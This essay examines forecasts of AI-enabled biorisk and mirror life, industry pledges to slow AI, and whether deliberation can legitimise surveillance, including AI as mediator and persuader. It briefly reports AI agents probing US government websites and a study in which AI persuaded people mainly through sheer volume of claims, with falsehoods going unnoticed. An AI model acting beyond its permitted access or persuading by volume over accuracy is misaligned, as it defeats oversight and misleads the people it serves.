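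AI has quickly become better at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test called ForecastBench, which, according to Epoch AI, takes some questions from prediction markets and others from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026 it announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that this had probably already happened. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. That February, the contest's organizer, Metaculus (2026), had projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

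The comparison with superforecasters is indirect because they last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024 and AI systems now answer different ones, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* made this objection before the July announcement, though the company has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. The institute plans a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

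*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out a limitation shared by people and AI. On questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which already combines many people's judgements. By August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price. A good score on these questions may therefore depend heavily on the price forecasters were given.

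### Forecasting AI-enabled biological risk

The most relevant forecasts concern biological weapons. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. They asked how likely humans were to accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028.

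The median expert put the annual chance at 0.3 per cent. That estimate rose to 1.5 per cent when the experts were asked to suppose that AI had reached certain capabilities, such as matching the best of several teams of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. If the risk stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3 per cent at the lower rate and 14 per cent at the higher one.

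The experts surveyed saw that AI matching the virologists might matter, but most expected it to happen only after 2030. Williams and colleagues then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already matched the virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert expected an annual risk of 1.25 per cent. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's summary of the study, reports that two measures together would bring this back down to 0.4 per cent. The first is for AI companies to keep their leading models closed and make their safeguards harder to bypass, and the second is a legal requirement for DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the measures would remove about 90 per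 cent of the added risk. But the figures are forecasts of an effect nobody has observed, and neither measure is fully in place.

Forecasters in a later survey erred in the opposite direction. Before Hong and colleagues announced the results of their laboratory trial, the institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the median forecaster expected 27 per cent of novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2 per cent did. Superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16 per cent, and the 17 virologists were furthest off, at 40 per cent. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but knowing the subject did not guarantee a good forecast.

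AI passed a written test much sooner than experts expected, but then helped beginners much less than forecasters expected. A government that relied on the first forecasts would have prepared too late for the test result, and relying on the second might have led it to overreact to that result.

The surveys also raise doubt about the 1.5 per cent estimate. The second group was surveyed after AI had matched the virologists, and its median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3 per cent. These were different people answering a slightly broader question, but their answer suggests that experts may overstate how much a future event would change their minds.

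### Why a good record may not carry over

Forecasters can learn from their mistakes in predicting hundreds of elections and share prices, but nobody gets this practice with civilization-destroying inventions. Even the outcome of a forecast about 2028 will teach people little, since a year without an epidemic is weak evidence of safety. If annual epidemic risks of 0.3 and 1.5 per cent seemed equally plausible at the start, it would take about 57 years without an epidemic to make the lower one twice as plausible as the higher.

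The usual way of scoring forecasts doesn't help much here either. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If no epidemic happens, a forecast of 0.3 per cent scores 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5 per cent scores 0.000225. That gap is nearly a hundred times smaller than the one the Forecasting Research Institute once measured between GPT-4.5, at 0.101, and superforecasters, at 0.081. Yet a fivefold difference in risk matters a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention.

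Researchers could partly solve this by scoring many unrelated forecasts of rare events. If a forecaster gives each of a thousand events a 0.3 per cent chance, about three should happen. The scores would show whether the forecaster handles small probabilities well in general, but not whether that skill extends to a technology with no close precedent and no market price to consult.

Officials also need to know how much a measure would reduce the risk. This is a harder kind of question, because they have to predict what would happen both with and without the measure. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers at the institute expect gradual improvement, but think AI is still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

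Finally, somebody has to ask the right question. Nobody could have asked in 1930 for the probability of a bomb based on a nuclear chain reaction, because Szilard didn't think of the chain reaction until 1933. AI may help here too. Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced systems can now come up with their own questions about the future. But a system that could think of an unknown weapon would itself be an information hazard.

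### Why informed people still disagree

Even the people who study these risks most closely disagree widely about their size. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives estimates of the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen will kill more than 1 per cent of the world's population by 2050. The median estimate was 1.5 per cent among superforecasters and 8 per cent among experts.

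Individual forecasters differ far more than these medians do. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of forecasters gave a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 a probability of 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Suppose that such an outbreak would cost $1 trillion, and that a protective programme costing $1 billion a year would halve the risk. The programme would save an expected $25 million a year at the bottom of the range, far less than it costs, and $5 billion a year at the top, five times its cost. Two officials with the same values could therefore disagree about the programme because they accept different forecasts.

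Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and saw one another's predictions. Twenty-six then lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, nine raised it and the rest didn't change it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the range of estimates narrowed notably. This gives some hope that shared evidence and deliberation can bring people to agree, though they can agree on an estimate that is wrong.

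Information hazards can prevent open discussion of a risk. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a large forecasting tournament whose organizers feared that discussing a question about engineered pathogens would spread dangerous ideas, so they asked it in a separate survey instead of the main event.

### Mirror life, a warning that came early

People act on a forecast more readily when they can profit from it. One entrepreneur told The Straits Times that hedge funds are the quickest buyers of AI forecasts because they can move fast when they expect to make money. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* suggests that working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than producing them. Nobody is as eager to buy protection against a catastrophe, so warnings about catastrophes depend more on persuasion and law to lead to action.

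The warning about mirror life has probably had the best chance of success so far. Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and most of their important sugars are right-handed. Scientists already make mirror-image molecules, which show promise as drugs because the body is slow to break them down. A mirror bacterium would be a whole organism made from them. Immune systems and the viruses that keep bacteria in check both recognize their targets largely by molecular shape, so a mirror bacterium might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

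On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to work towards mirror organisms, as HuffPost Greece's *«Mirror Life»* recounts. They published an article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. Some worked at the forefront of the field, and several had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They estimated that the first mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would require major technical advances and large-scale investment. Because so much difficult work remained, they could explain the danger publicly without giving anyone usable instructions.

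Some researchers acted on the warning themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota and one of the 38, told the Guardian in 2024 that she had been working towards a mirror cell but had changed course after studying the risks. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le Journal, reports that the international research community took up the subject. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea, but adds that preventing it is proving difficult.

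Public bodies and policy researchers have since taken up the issue. The Russian-language site kz24.news reports in *Опасность зеркальной жизни* that in 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned of potentially catastrophic consequences from mirror life. It also reports that in July the research organization RAND proposed a strategy to ensure that nobody anywhere creates mirror life, and that experts met at a conference in Singapore on 28 September.

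Creating mirror bacteria would be expensive, so funders have unusual power here. The 2024 article recommended that they make clear they would not support such attempts. But kz24.news reports that in 2026 *The Economist* was still urging countries to agree not to fund the work. The magazine also urged them to control orders for unusual biochemical ingredients and restrict AI systems that could help.

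No treaty specifically forbids making a mirror organism. The Biological Weapons Convention would cover one intended as a weapon, but it allows biological research for peaceful purposes. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions in June 2026. In October, The Straits Times called for global rules, screening of DNA and RNA orders, and limits on work aimed at mirror life. Nearly two years after the warning, restraint still depends mainly on scientists and funders choosing not to proceed.

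It is hard to decide which research to restrict. Almost nobody wants to ban mirror molecules, but better methods of making them for medicine would also make it easier to create a mirror cell. The danger is also uncertain because nobody has ever seen a mirror organism. British government advisers noted that a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it harder to infect ordinary cells, kz24.news reports.

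These obstacles are mild compared with those other warnings face. Only a few laboratories could attempt the work, no industry depends on creating a mirror bacterium, and no country would obviously gain by having the first one. The warning also only had to persuade responsible scientists. If the techniques became cheap before any binding controls existed, someone in the apocalyptic residual could read the same 299-page report and see a reason to go ahead.

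### Nuclear weapons and AI, where restraint costs more

Bostrom uses nuclear weapons to show that governments can agree about a danger and still not remove it. After the Second World War, many of the scientists who had built the bomb wanted international control of atomic energy, but they no longer controlled nuclear policy. By 1986 the two superpowers had about 70,000 warheads. Bostrom notes that eliminating most of them would have greatly reduced the danger and could have saved more than $10 trillion.

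Nuclear disarmament was difficult mainly because each side feared that the other would secretly keep some weapons. Reliable inspection might have reduced that fear, but a better forecast of the probability of war would not have removed it. People disagreed about that probability. President Kennedy put the odds that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, whereas the scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the risk had always been very low.

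Nuclear arsenals have shrunk more since then than the phrase "limited disarmament" suggests. The world now has about 12,000 warheads, more than 80 per cent below the peak, though these are still enough to devastate civilization. Bostrom considers whether governments would have done more if the danger had been greater, but calls this possibility "rather shaky ground" on which to rest the fate of civilization.

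AI companies have a similar reason not to stop alone. Suppose that releasing a model a year early would earn a company $20 billion but add a 1 per cent chance of an accident costing the world $10 trillion. The expected harm to the world is $100 billion, five times what the company would earn. But if the company is worth $500 billion and cannot lose more than that, its own expected loss is only $5 billion. Releasing early then gives it an expected gain of $15 billion, even if everybody agrees on the probabilities.

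Events in 2026 tested whether warnings from inside the industry could overcome this incentive. In February, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. In September, according to the broadcaster NDTV, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it.

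OpenAI went further and paused training of its latest models after its AI agents probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported in late September. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. NDTV Profit described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. It may make the companies more careful, but it doesn't oblige any of them to slow down.

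By early October the accord was only days old, so its effects were still unknown. The warnings had led companies to make promises, and an incident had led one company to stop some of its work. The coordinated slowdown that Amodei wanted had not happened. It would require the companies to trust their competitors or accept an authority that could make them all comply.

### How much time each measure needs

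Whether a warning comes in time depends on the protective measure it is meant to prompt, since some take days and others take decades. Two cases give rough figures for a voluntary pause and a treaty. Scientists raised concerns about recombinant DNA research in June 1973 and called for a voluntary pause in July 1974, about a year later. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could damage the ozone layer, and governments signed a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, 13 years later, in 1987.

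| Measure | Time needed | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a pathogen to a DNA screening list | Days | Assumes that suppliers already screen |
| Voluntary pause by a few known laboratories | About a year | Recombinant DNA |
| National law on a new technology | One to several years | Rough estimate |
| Clean air in half of a country's buildings | Ten years | Fitting 5 per cent of buildings a year |
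| High-tech Panopticon | Many years | Bostrom's estimate |
| Treaty that most countries accept | 13 years or more | Montreal Protocol |

If the scientists who warned about mirror life are right, the first mirror bacterium could be created as early as the end of 2034. A treaty that took as long as the Montreal Protocol, the best-known environmental success by governments, would be ready for signature in early 2038. Even with an unusually early warning and wide agreement, governments would have to move faster than that or rely on funders and national laws in the meantime.

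A warning of days or hours, like the one in Bostrom's story of the blogger, leaves time only to use measures that are already in place. A country that had made DNA screening compulsory, fitted air filters and stockpiled masks could add the new pathogen to the screening list and tell people to put the masks on, but a country without these measures could do little.

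## Whether public deliberation can make intrusive measures legitimate

Protective measures often have to be in place before anybody attacks, so governments would be restricting people's freedom because of a danger that most of them have never seen. Some advocates of collective reasoning accept this and claim that public deliberation could make even intrusive measures legitimate. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

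1. A coercive measure is legitimate if the people subject to it could accept the reasons for it.
2. Good deliberation tests those reasons and tends to weed out the bad ones.
3. Measures that survive good deliberation can therefore be legitimate, and they will be no broader than the reasons require.

The first premise comes from theories of public justification. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably endorse. David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), requires that political power be justified in terms acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He denies that expertise gives anyone a right to rule, and his reply to the expert is: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The same reply would apply to a superpower that imposed a solution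 on everyone else, even if it was right about the danger.

Neither philosopher requires everyone to actually agree. A person who wants to end civilization will reject any measure against him, but his objection doesn't count because it is unreasonable. Somebody has to decide which objections are reasonable, though, and a government under pressure may be tempted to label its ordinary critics unreasonable too.

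The second premise belongs to epistemic democracy, the view that democratic procedures are valuable partly because they tend to find good answers. Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that large, inclusive groups can do better than small groups of experts, because people who think differently notice different problems. She also draws on a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet. If 101 people each have a 55 per cent chance of judging correctly whether a measure is necessary, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. But if officials have selected the evidence so that each person has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority will be right only about 16 per cent of the time, and adding more people would lower that figure further.

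Even if both premises are true, a legitimate measure could still be very intrusive. In the "easy nukes" scenario, a well-informed public might conclude that everybody had to be watched. Deliberation limits a measure to what the danger requires, which is a weak limit when the danger is extreme.

### Who bears the burden

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron questions whether "balancing" liberty against security describes what usually happens. In *Security and Liberty* (2003), he points out that people talk as if everyone gave up some liberty and everyone became safer. In practice, most people may lose very little, while the police stop, question and detain members of a few minorities. Waldron adds that taking away liberties gives the state more power, itself a danger. He also argues that much of the public pressure for new restrictions comes from a wish to see the government do something striking.

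*How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* also questions balancing liberty against security, but it reaches a different conclusion from Waldron's. It argues that people enter a social contract for the sake of security and that nobody can enjoy liberty without personal safety, so the two can't be weighed against each other. This is a good reason to take mass destruction seriously, but it doesn't settle whose safety counts. In *Safety and Security*, Waldron treats security as something that individuals and populations have, distinct from the power of the state. On that view, a measure that protects most people while exposing a minority to arbitrary arrest makes the minority less secure in one respect.

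Majority voting doesn't protect a minority affected by an intrusive measure. If a measure affects only 5 per cent of the population, the other 95 per cent can approve it without bearing any of the burden. A representative sample doesn't guarantee that the affected group will be heard either. If participants are randomly assigned to discussion tables of eight, about two-thirds of the tables will include nobody from that 5 per cent.

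*Developing the Citizen Summit Method* (Dibb, Ball and Degli Esposti, 2025) mentions a public outcry in Birmingham in 2010 over the dense installation of number-plate cameras in a mainly Muslim area. A counter-terrorism fund had paid for the cameras, but the police had told residents mostly about ordinary crime. Residents might have accepted the cameras had they known the real reasons, but nobody had given them that choice. The police eventually took the cameras down.

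Watching everybody avoids part of Waldron's objection, because people who vote for cameras must also wear them. Bostrom's milder variant, in which only "individuals of heightened concern" wear a tag, does much less harm overall but puts nearly all of it on a few people. Deliberation about a targeted system would therefore have a greater need than deliberation about a universal one for safeguards such as a guaranteed hearing for the people it targets, or compensation for those it wrongly suspects.

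### When the reasons are too dangerous to publish

People can't test reasons they are not allowed to know, and this is the hardest problem for the argument. Bostrom notes that the ban on nuclear physics in his story would face enormous legal and political challenges, especially because the government couldn't explain it in any detail.

In *Who Holds the Balance?*, Sagar (2009) analyses the problem for ordinary state secrets. He imagines a country called Peacestan, whose government says that its neighbour Warstan is about to invade and that only a curfew can help. The citizens want to know how likely an attack is and whether a curfew would prevent it. The government replies that publishing the evidence would reveal its sources. News then leaks that Warstan has been buying gas masks, and the citizens give in. They would have judged differently if they had known that Warstan was buying party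 masks.

In principle, anyone in Peacestan can judge whether the curfew is worthwhile, but the government alone decides whether the evidence is too dangerous to publish, so it controls what everybody else has to go on. Citizens who suspect it of exaggerating have to ask the same government to release the files that would prove it. Sagar calls the body with this power a gatekeeper and argues that institutional reform can't remove the problem, because somebody always has to decide what is safe to publish.

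One partial answer is to show the evidence to a small panel with security clearance. The constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman has proposed giving opposition parties a majority on the legislature's oversight committees during an emergency, and immediate access to all documents. Sagar objects that legislators tend to defer to the government in a crisis, and he expects those who don't to quarrel along party lines. He adds that the officials who hold the documents could still mislead legislators.

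Choosing the panel by lottery would reduce the partisanship but increase the risk of a leak. If each member independently had a 1 per cent chance of revealing the secret, the chance of a leak would be about 11 per cent for a panel of 12 and 87 per cent for an assembly of 200. Most citizens would still not know the reasons, so they would have to rely on the word of the few people who did rather than judging the reasons themselves.

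Another answer is to publish the evidence later. This can expose a false claim, but often too late for the people it harmed. In 1942 the American government began forcing about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, out of their homes and into camps. It claimed military necessity, and in 1944 the Supreme Court accepted the claim when it upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction for refusing to leave. Researchers later found that government lawyers had withheld intelligence reports that contradicted the claim, and a federal judge overturned Korematsu's conviction in 1983.

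Delaying disclosure works better for secrets about spies than for secrets about weapons. An agent's name usually becomes harmless after a few decades, but a simple bomb recipe might work just as well in a hundred years. A government could publish instructions for releasing a pathogen once everybody had a vaccine, but if no defence ever arrived, it could never show that its measures had been justified.

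Citizens could also judge the rules and leave individual cases to others. They might debate a law that lets officials screen every DNA order once two independent groups of biologists confirm that a small team could make a pandemic virus. The law would never let officials monitor homes. Citizens could discuss whether this rule is fair without knowing which virus it is. This fits Rawls's view well, since he asks citizens to endorse the essentials of a constitution, not each decision made under it. But the public would no longer check whether the condition for screening had been met, and a government that wanted more power could falsely claim that it had been.

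A country could combine all three, with an assembly to set the rule, a cleared panel to apply it and a duty to publish once that is safe. The panel would still depend on officials to hand over the evidence. For ordinary secrets, Sagar suggests that an independent and competitive press may be among the most important defences against abuse. But when the secret concerns an easily made weapon, a journalist who exposed the evidence might also spread the method for making it.

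The problem is less serious for dangers that are still hard to create, such as mirror life, but governments would want the most intrusive powers when a weapon was easy to make.

### What citizens accepted when they deliberated about surveillance

Between January and March 2014, the European research project SurPRISE held 12 citizen summits in nine countries, with about 200 participants per country. Including smaller meetings, the project involved about 2,000 people, according to SurPRISE's *Final publishable summary report*. Participants received a magazine about surveillance in advance. At the summits, they watched short films in which police, campaigners, companies and academics disagreed. They discussed the films at small tables, voted with keypads and wrote recommendations.

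At the British summits, 214 people met in a Birmingham hotel and considered smart CCTV, which compares camera images with a database, and deep packet inspection, which can read what people send over the internet. Dibb and colleagues report how many agreed with statements about each technology.

| Statement | Smart CCTV | Deep packet inspection |
|---|---|---|
| It is an effective security tool | 77 per cent | 57 per cent |
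| It improves national security | 80 per cent | 66 per cent |
| The intrusion is justified | 68 per cent | 46 per cent |
| The agencies using it are trustworthy | 30 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Those agencies do not abuse their power | 16 per cent | 12 per cent |

Most participants accepted the intrusion from smart cameras, though few were confident that the agencies using them behaved well. Dibb and colleagues suggest that familiarity may explain some of this acceptance, because British streets already had many cameras. Getting used to a measure is a weaker basis for legitimacy than accepting the reasons for it.

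Deliberation made the British participants more wary of surveillance technology. By the end, 30 per cent said they had become more negative about it and 15 per cent more positive. The share worried about their own privacy rose from 35 to 69 per cent. Yet 90 per cent still thought such technologies helped national security. This is some evidence for the second premise, since people who had heard both sides still supported the general aim but became more critical of the means.

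*Beyond the security paradox* (Pavone et al., 2017) found that 59 per cent of participants across the nine countries wanted surveillance technologies in routine use for national security, but 69 per cent wanted governments to prioritise alternatives. Participants in every country set similar conditions. They asked for international law and public oversight, a clear purpose for each use, limits on what agencies collect, and a right to see, correct and delete their data. They also wanted evidence that the technology was worth its cost, and action on poverty and other causes of crime.

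Careful design could meet many of these conditions. A system like SecureDNA, for instance, has a narrow purpose and reveals very little. Other conditions would be harder to reconcile with stopping a pathogen attack. Participants distrusted private companies and wanted security to stay in public hands, whereas DNA screening relies on companies to check their own customers. They also wanted agencies to notify anyone under surveillance, even if this might jeopardize an operation. Telling a plotter that the police are watching him could be disastrous if one release would kill billions. SurPRISE recommends a more workable version, in which the police must notify people afterwards.

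SurPRISE reports that trust in institutions strongly influenced whether people found a technology acceptable, while perceived threat had only a limited effect. If this holds for larger dangers, a government could not win consent for intrusive powers just by convincing people that the danger was real. It might do better to show that it had not misused its existing powers. But the participants were thinking about crime and terrorism, and people who feared a pathogen that could kill them all might answer differently. *Data, Drones and Citizens' Privacy, Liberty, and Security in the European Union* compares the summits with two large survey projects, which also found that acceptance depended heavily on context.

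Participants also preferred surveillance of specific targets to surveillance of everyone. This helps the case for narrower measures, but it raises Waldron's objection again, since people may prefer targeted systems partly because they don't expect to be the target.

In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, held a smaller and much longer exercise in Britain, bringing together 50 members of the public to discuss facial recognition, fingerprinting and similar technologies. They spent 60 hours in workshops and questioned police strategists, developers, regulators and campaigners. The institute's report, *The Citizens’ Biometrics Council* (2021), says the participants asked for stronger legislation, an independent body with real authority, and minimum standards for design and use. They concluded that neither government nor industry had shown that it could be trusted to watch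 the public, according to Biometric Update's *It's all about trust when the public discusses biometric surveillance*.

Members met again in November 2022 to comment on how the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data regulator, planned to handle biometric data. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023), they made detailed recommendations on consent, transparency, storage and ways to opt out. An opt-out makes sense for a fingerprint reader at work, but it would defeat a system for catching weapon-makers, who would have the strongest reason to opt out.

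More recent opinion research by the ICO found that 65 per cent of people were comfortable with facial recognition, especially for familiar uses such as unlocking a phone or passing through an airport. A government could cite that figure to support cameras in every street, although the people surveyed had mostly been thinking of their phones. Better technology wouldn't remove the need to ask about each use separately, because, as the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, police can use an accurate system to over-police marginalized communities.

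Neither exercise had the power to make law, and the SurPRISE samples were not statistically representative. The organizers also chose the technologies and wrote the questions, so the summits were closer to consultation than to full participation, as Dibb and colleagues acknowledge. The results show that ordinary people can set sensible conditions for surveillance, but not that they would regard a measure as legitimate once it affected them.

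### AI as mediator

Sixty hours of workshops for 50 people is expensive, and AI could let many more people take part. In the best-known experiment, published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question about British politics. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might support, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The group saw the winning statement, criticized it and received a revised version.

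In experiments with more than 5,700 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. They rated the AI's statements as clearer and less biased, and the groups became less divided. The revised statements took account of dissenting opinions while respecting the majority's view. This matters for Waldron's objection because such a mediator could make sure that a minority's complaint reached people who had never had to think about it.

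The language model is now several generations old, so its writing is weak evidence of what current systems can do. The more lasting limitation is that the system was built to find statements people would endorse and did not check facts. If everyone in a group falsely believed that a pathogen was harmless, a statement saying so could win unanimous support.

A larger trial took place in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025. Nearly 8,000 residents proposed ideas for the town's future and cast more than a million votes on them, and AI software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped sort and summarize the results. This shows that such tools can work with a whole town. But residents know a great deal about their own roads and parks, whereas most people know little or nothing about the danger of an engineered virus and would depend far more on whoever explained it to them.

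### AI as persuader

An AI that explains the danger could also push people towards the answer its operators wanted. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders across four experiments and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, people in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader and then rated it again.

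The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, received about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The debaters remained less persuasive than the AI even after being coached with it. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give real money to charity.

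AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to about the length and speed of the debaters', it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners felt the persuader had lied.

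These results are a serious problem for the second premise, because they suggest that people can come to agree without testing the reasons. Suppose that 120 members of a 200-person assembly oppose a surveillance law and 80 support it, and that the law needs a two-thirds majority, or 134 votes. In the experiments, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders. If the same happened in the assembly and no supporters changed their minds, AI would raise support to about 138 votes, enough to pass the law, while human persuaders would raise it only to between about 109 and 121.

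A real assembly would hear from both sides, whereas each persuader in the experiments argued for one. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. An assembly could therefore vote again after several months to see whether its support had lasted. It could also give each side the same number of words, so that neither could win just by making more claims. AI-powered reliability tracking, which Forethought's researchers have discussed, could also show members how often a source had been wrong.

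None of these safeguards would work well if the evidence were secret. Fact-checkers can't check a claim about a pathogen they aren't allowed to study, and a government that says it has only weeks to act won't wait for a second vote. Whoever controlled both the evidence and the most persuasive AI could win very high public support for a measure nobody else had been able to examine. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the companies that supply the AI could also gain power, because they can decide which positions their models can be used to argue for.

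### Whether one country's consent can bind another

Bostrom's hardest cases require every state to take part. But if a measure is legitimate because the people subject to it could accept the reasons for it, a vote in one country does not justify watching people in another. Arash Abizadeh makes a similar argument about immigration in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008). He says that a state that uses force to keep foreigners out is coercing them, so it owes a justification to them as well as to its own citizens.

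Requiring every country's agreement would give each one a veto. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, there would be only about a 14 per cent chance that all of them would agree. A government's agreement also may not represent its people, since a dictator could sign a surveillance treaty and use it against his opponents.

Self-defence can justify overriding the veto. A country may stop a neighbour from poisoning a river they share, even if the neighbour's citizens voted for the pollution. Estlund's idea of "normative consent" leads to a similar result. He argues that if it would be wrong to refuse consent to an authority, the refusal has no force. Applied to states, this would mean that a country could not exempt itself from a fair and necessary safeguard against mass death just by refusing consent.

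Both arguments depend on the danger being real and the measure being necessary. A country that demanded cameras abroad would have to prove both to people who had no reason to trust it, and the proof might give a rival government instructions for making the weapon. Scientists from several countries could examine the evidence together and report only their conclusion, but the public would again have to trust a panel instead of judging the reasons for itself.

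The summits suggest that people in different countries would also judge the same evidence differently. In SurPRISE's figures, 91 per cent of Spanish participants worried that surveillance technologies were eroding privacy, compared with 38 per cent of Hungarians. Pavone and colleagues found that Hungarian and Spanish participants considered such technologies more acceptable if they served national security, while Germans and Austrians accepted them only if they made individuals safer. Germans, Austrians and Swiss tended to think of privacy as a right to be left alone, and some Germans linked their distrust to their country's history.

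People can deliberate across borders. In 2022 Meta and Stanford University organized discussions of bullying in virtual reality among about 6,000 people in 32 countries, with software moderating the small groups. Participants in the European summits asked for international oversight, and those at one British table wanted a publicly elected body, "either national or worldwide", to control the security agencies. A worldwide assembly could help governments find rules that people in many countries would accept, though no existing institution could make every government follow the assembly's advice.

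The less a measure interferes with life in other countries, the less foreign consent it needs. A country whose citizens had approved DNA screening could require it of every company that sold DNA there, including foreign ones. Companies that refused would lose customers there, but nobody abroad would have to submit to a search. Using force to stop the sale of unscreened DNA in other countries would require powers over foreigners that the country's voters could not give it.

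## Whether oversight and expiry dates keep security powers limited

A public that approves a narrow security power cannot bind the officials who use it ten years later. Supporters of such powers usually propose two safeguards. Outsiders check how officials use the power, and the power ends on a set date unless legislators renew it. If these safeguards fail, citizens will have consented to a broader power than the one they discussed.

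### Why powers grow, and what holds them back

Once a state has collected data, it can easily use it for something else. In 2020 Singapore's government promised to use data from its TraceTogether app only to trace Covid contacts. In January 2021 ministers admitted that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police access to seven kinds of serious crime, which was stricter than the existing law but looser than the promise.

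The people who run a programme also have reasons to defend it. They know its successes, which are often secret, and they expect to be blamed if an attack happens after the programme is cut. They are rarely blamed for searching an innocent person's messages if that person never finds out.

Fear speeds up the expansion of security powers. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The economic historian Robert Higgs argues in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments expand during crises and afterwards shrink only part of the way back. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule dispute this in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), pointing out that American governments dropped many wartime restrictions once the wars were over. That pattern may not hold for counterterrorism powers, because terrorism rarely has a clear end date.

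Warrants restrain officials by making them give a judge their reasons before they search, and they leave a record. When the FBI wiretapped Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, its applications contained 17 significant errors and omissions. Locke Step argues in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter, that an inspector could count those errors only because there were sworn applications to read. Independent reviewers can look at thousands of cases together and notice patterns a judge would miss, and reporting duties let legislators see whether use of a power is rising. But reviewers and reports usually can't stop anything by themselves.

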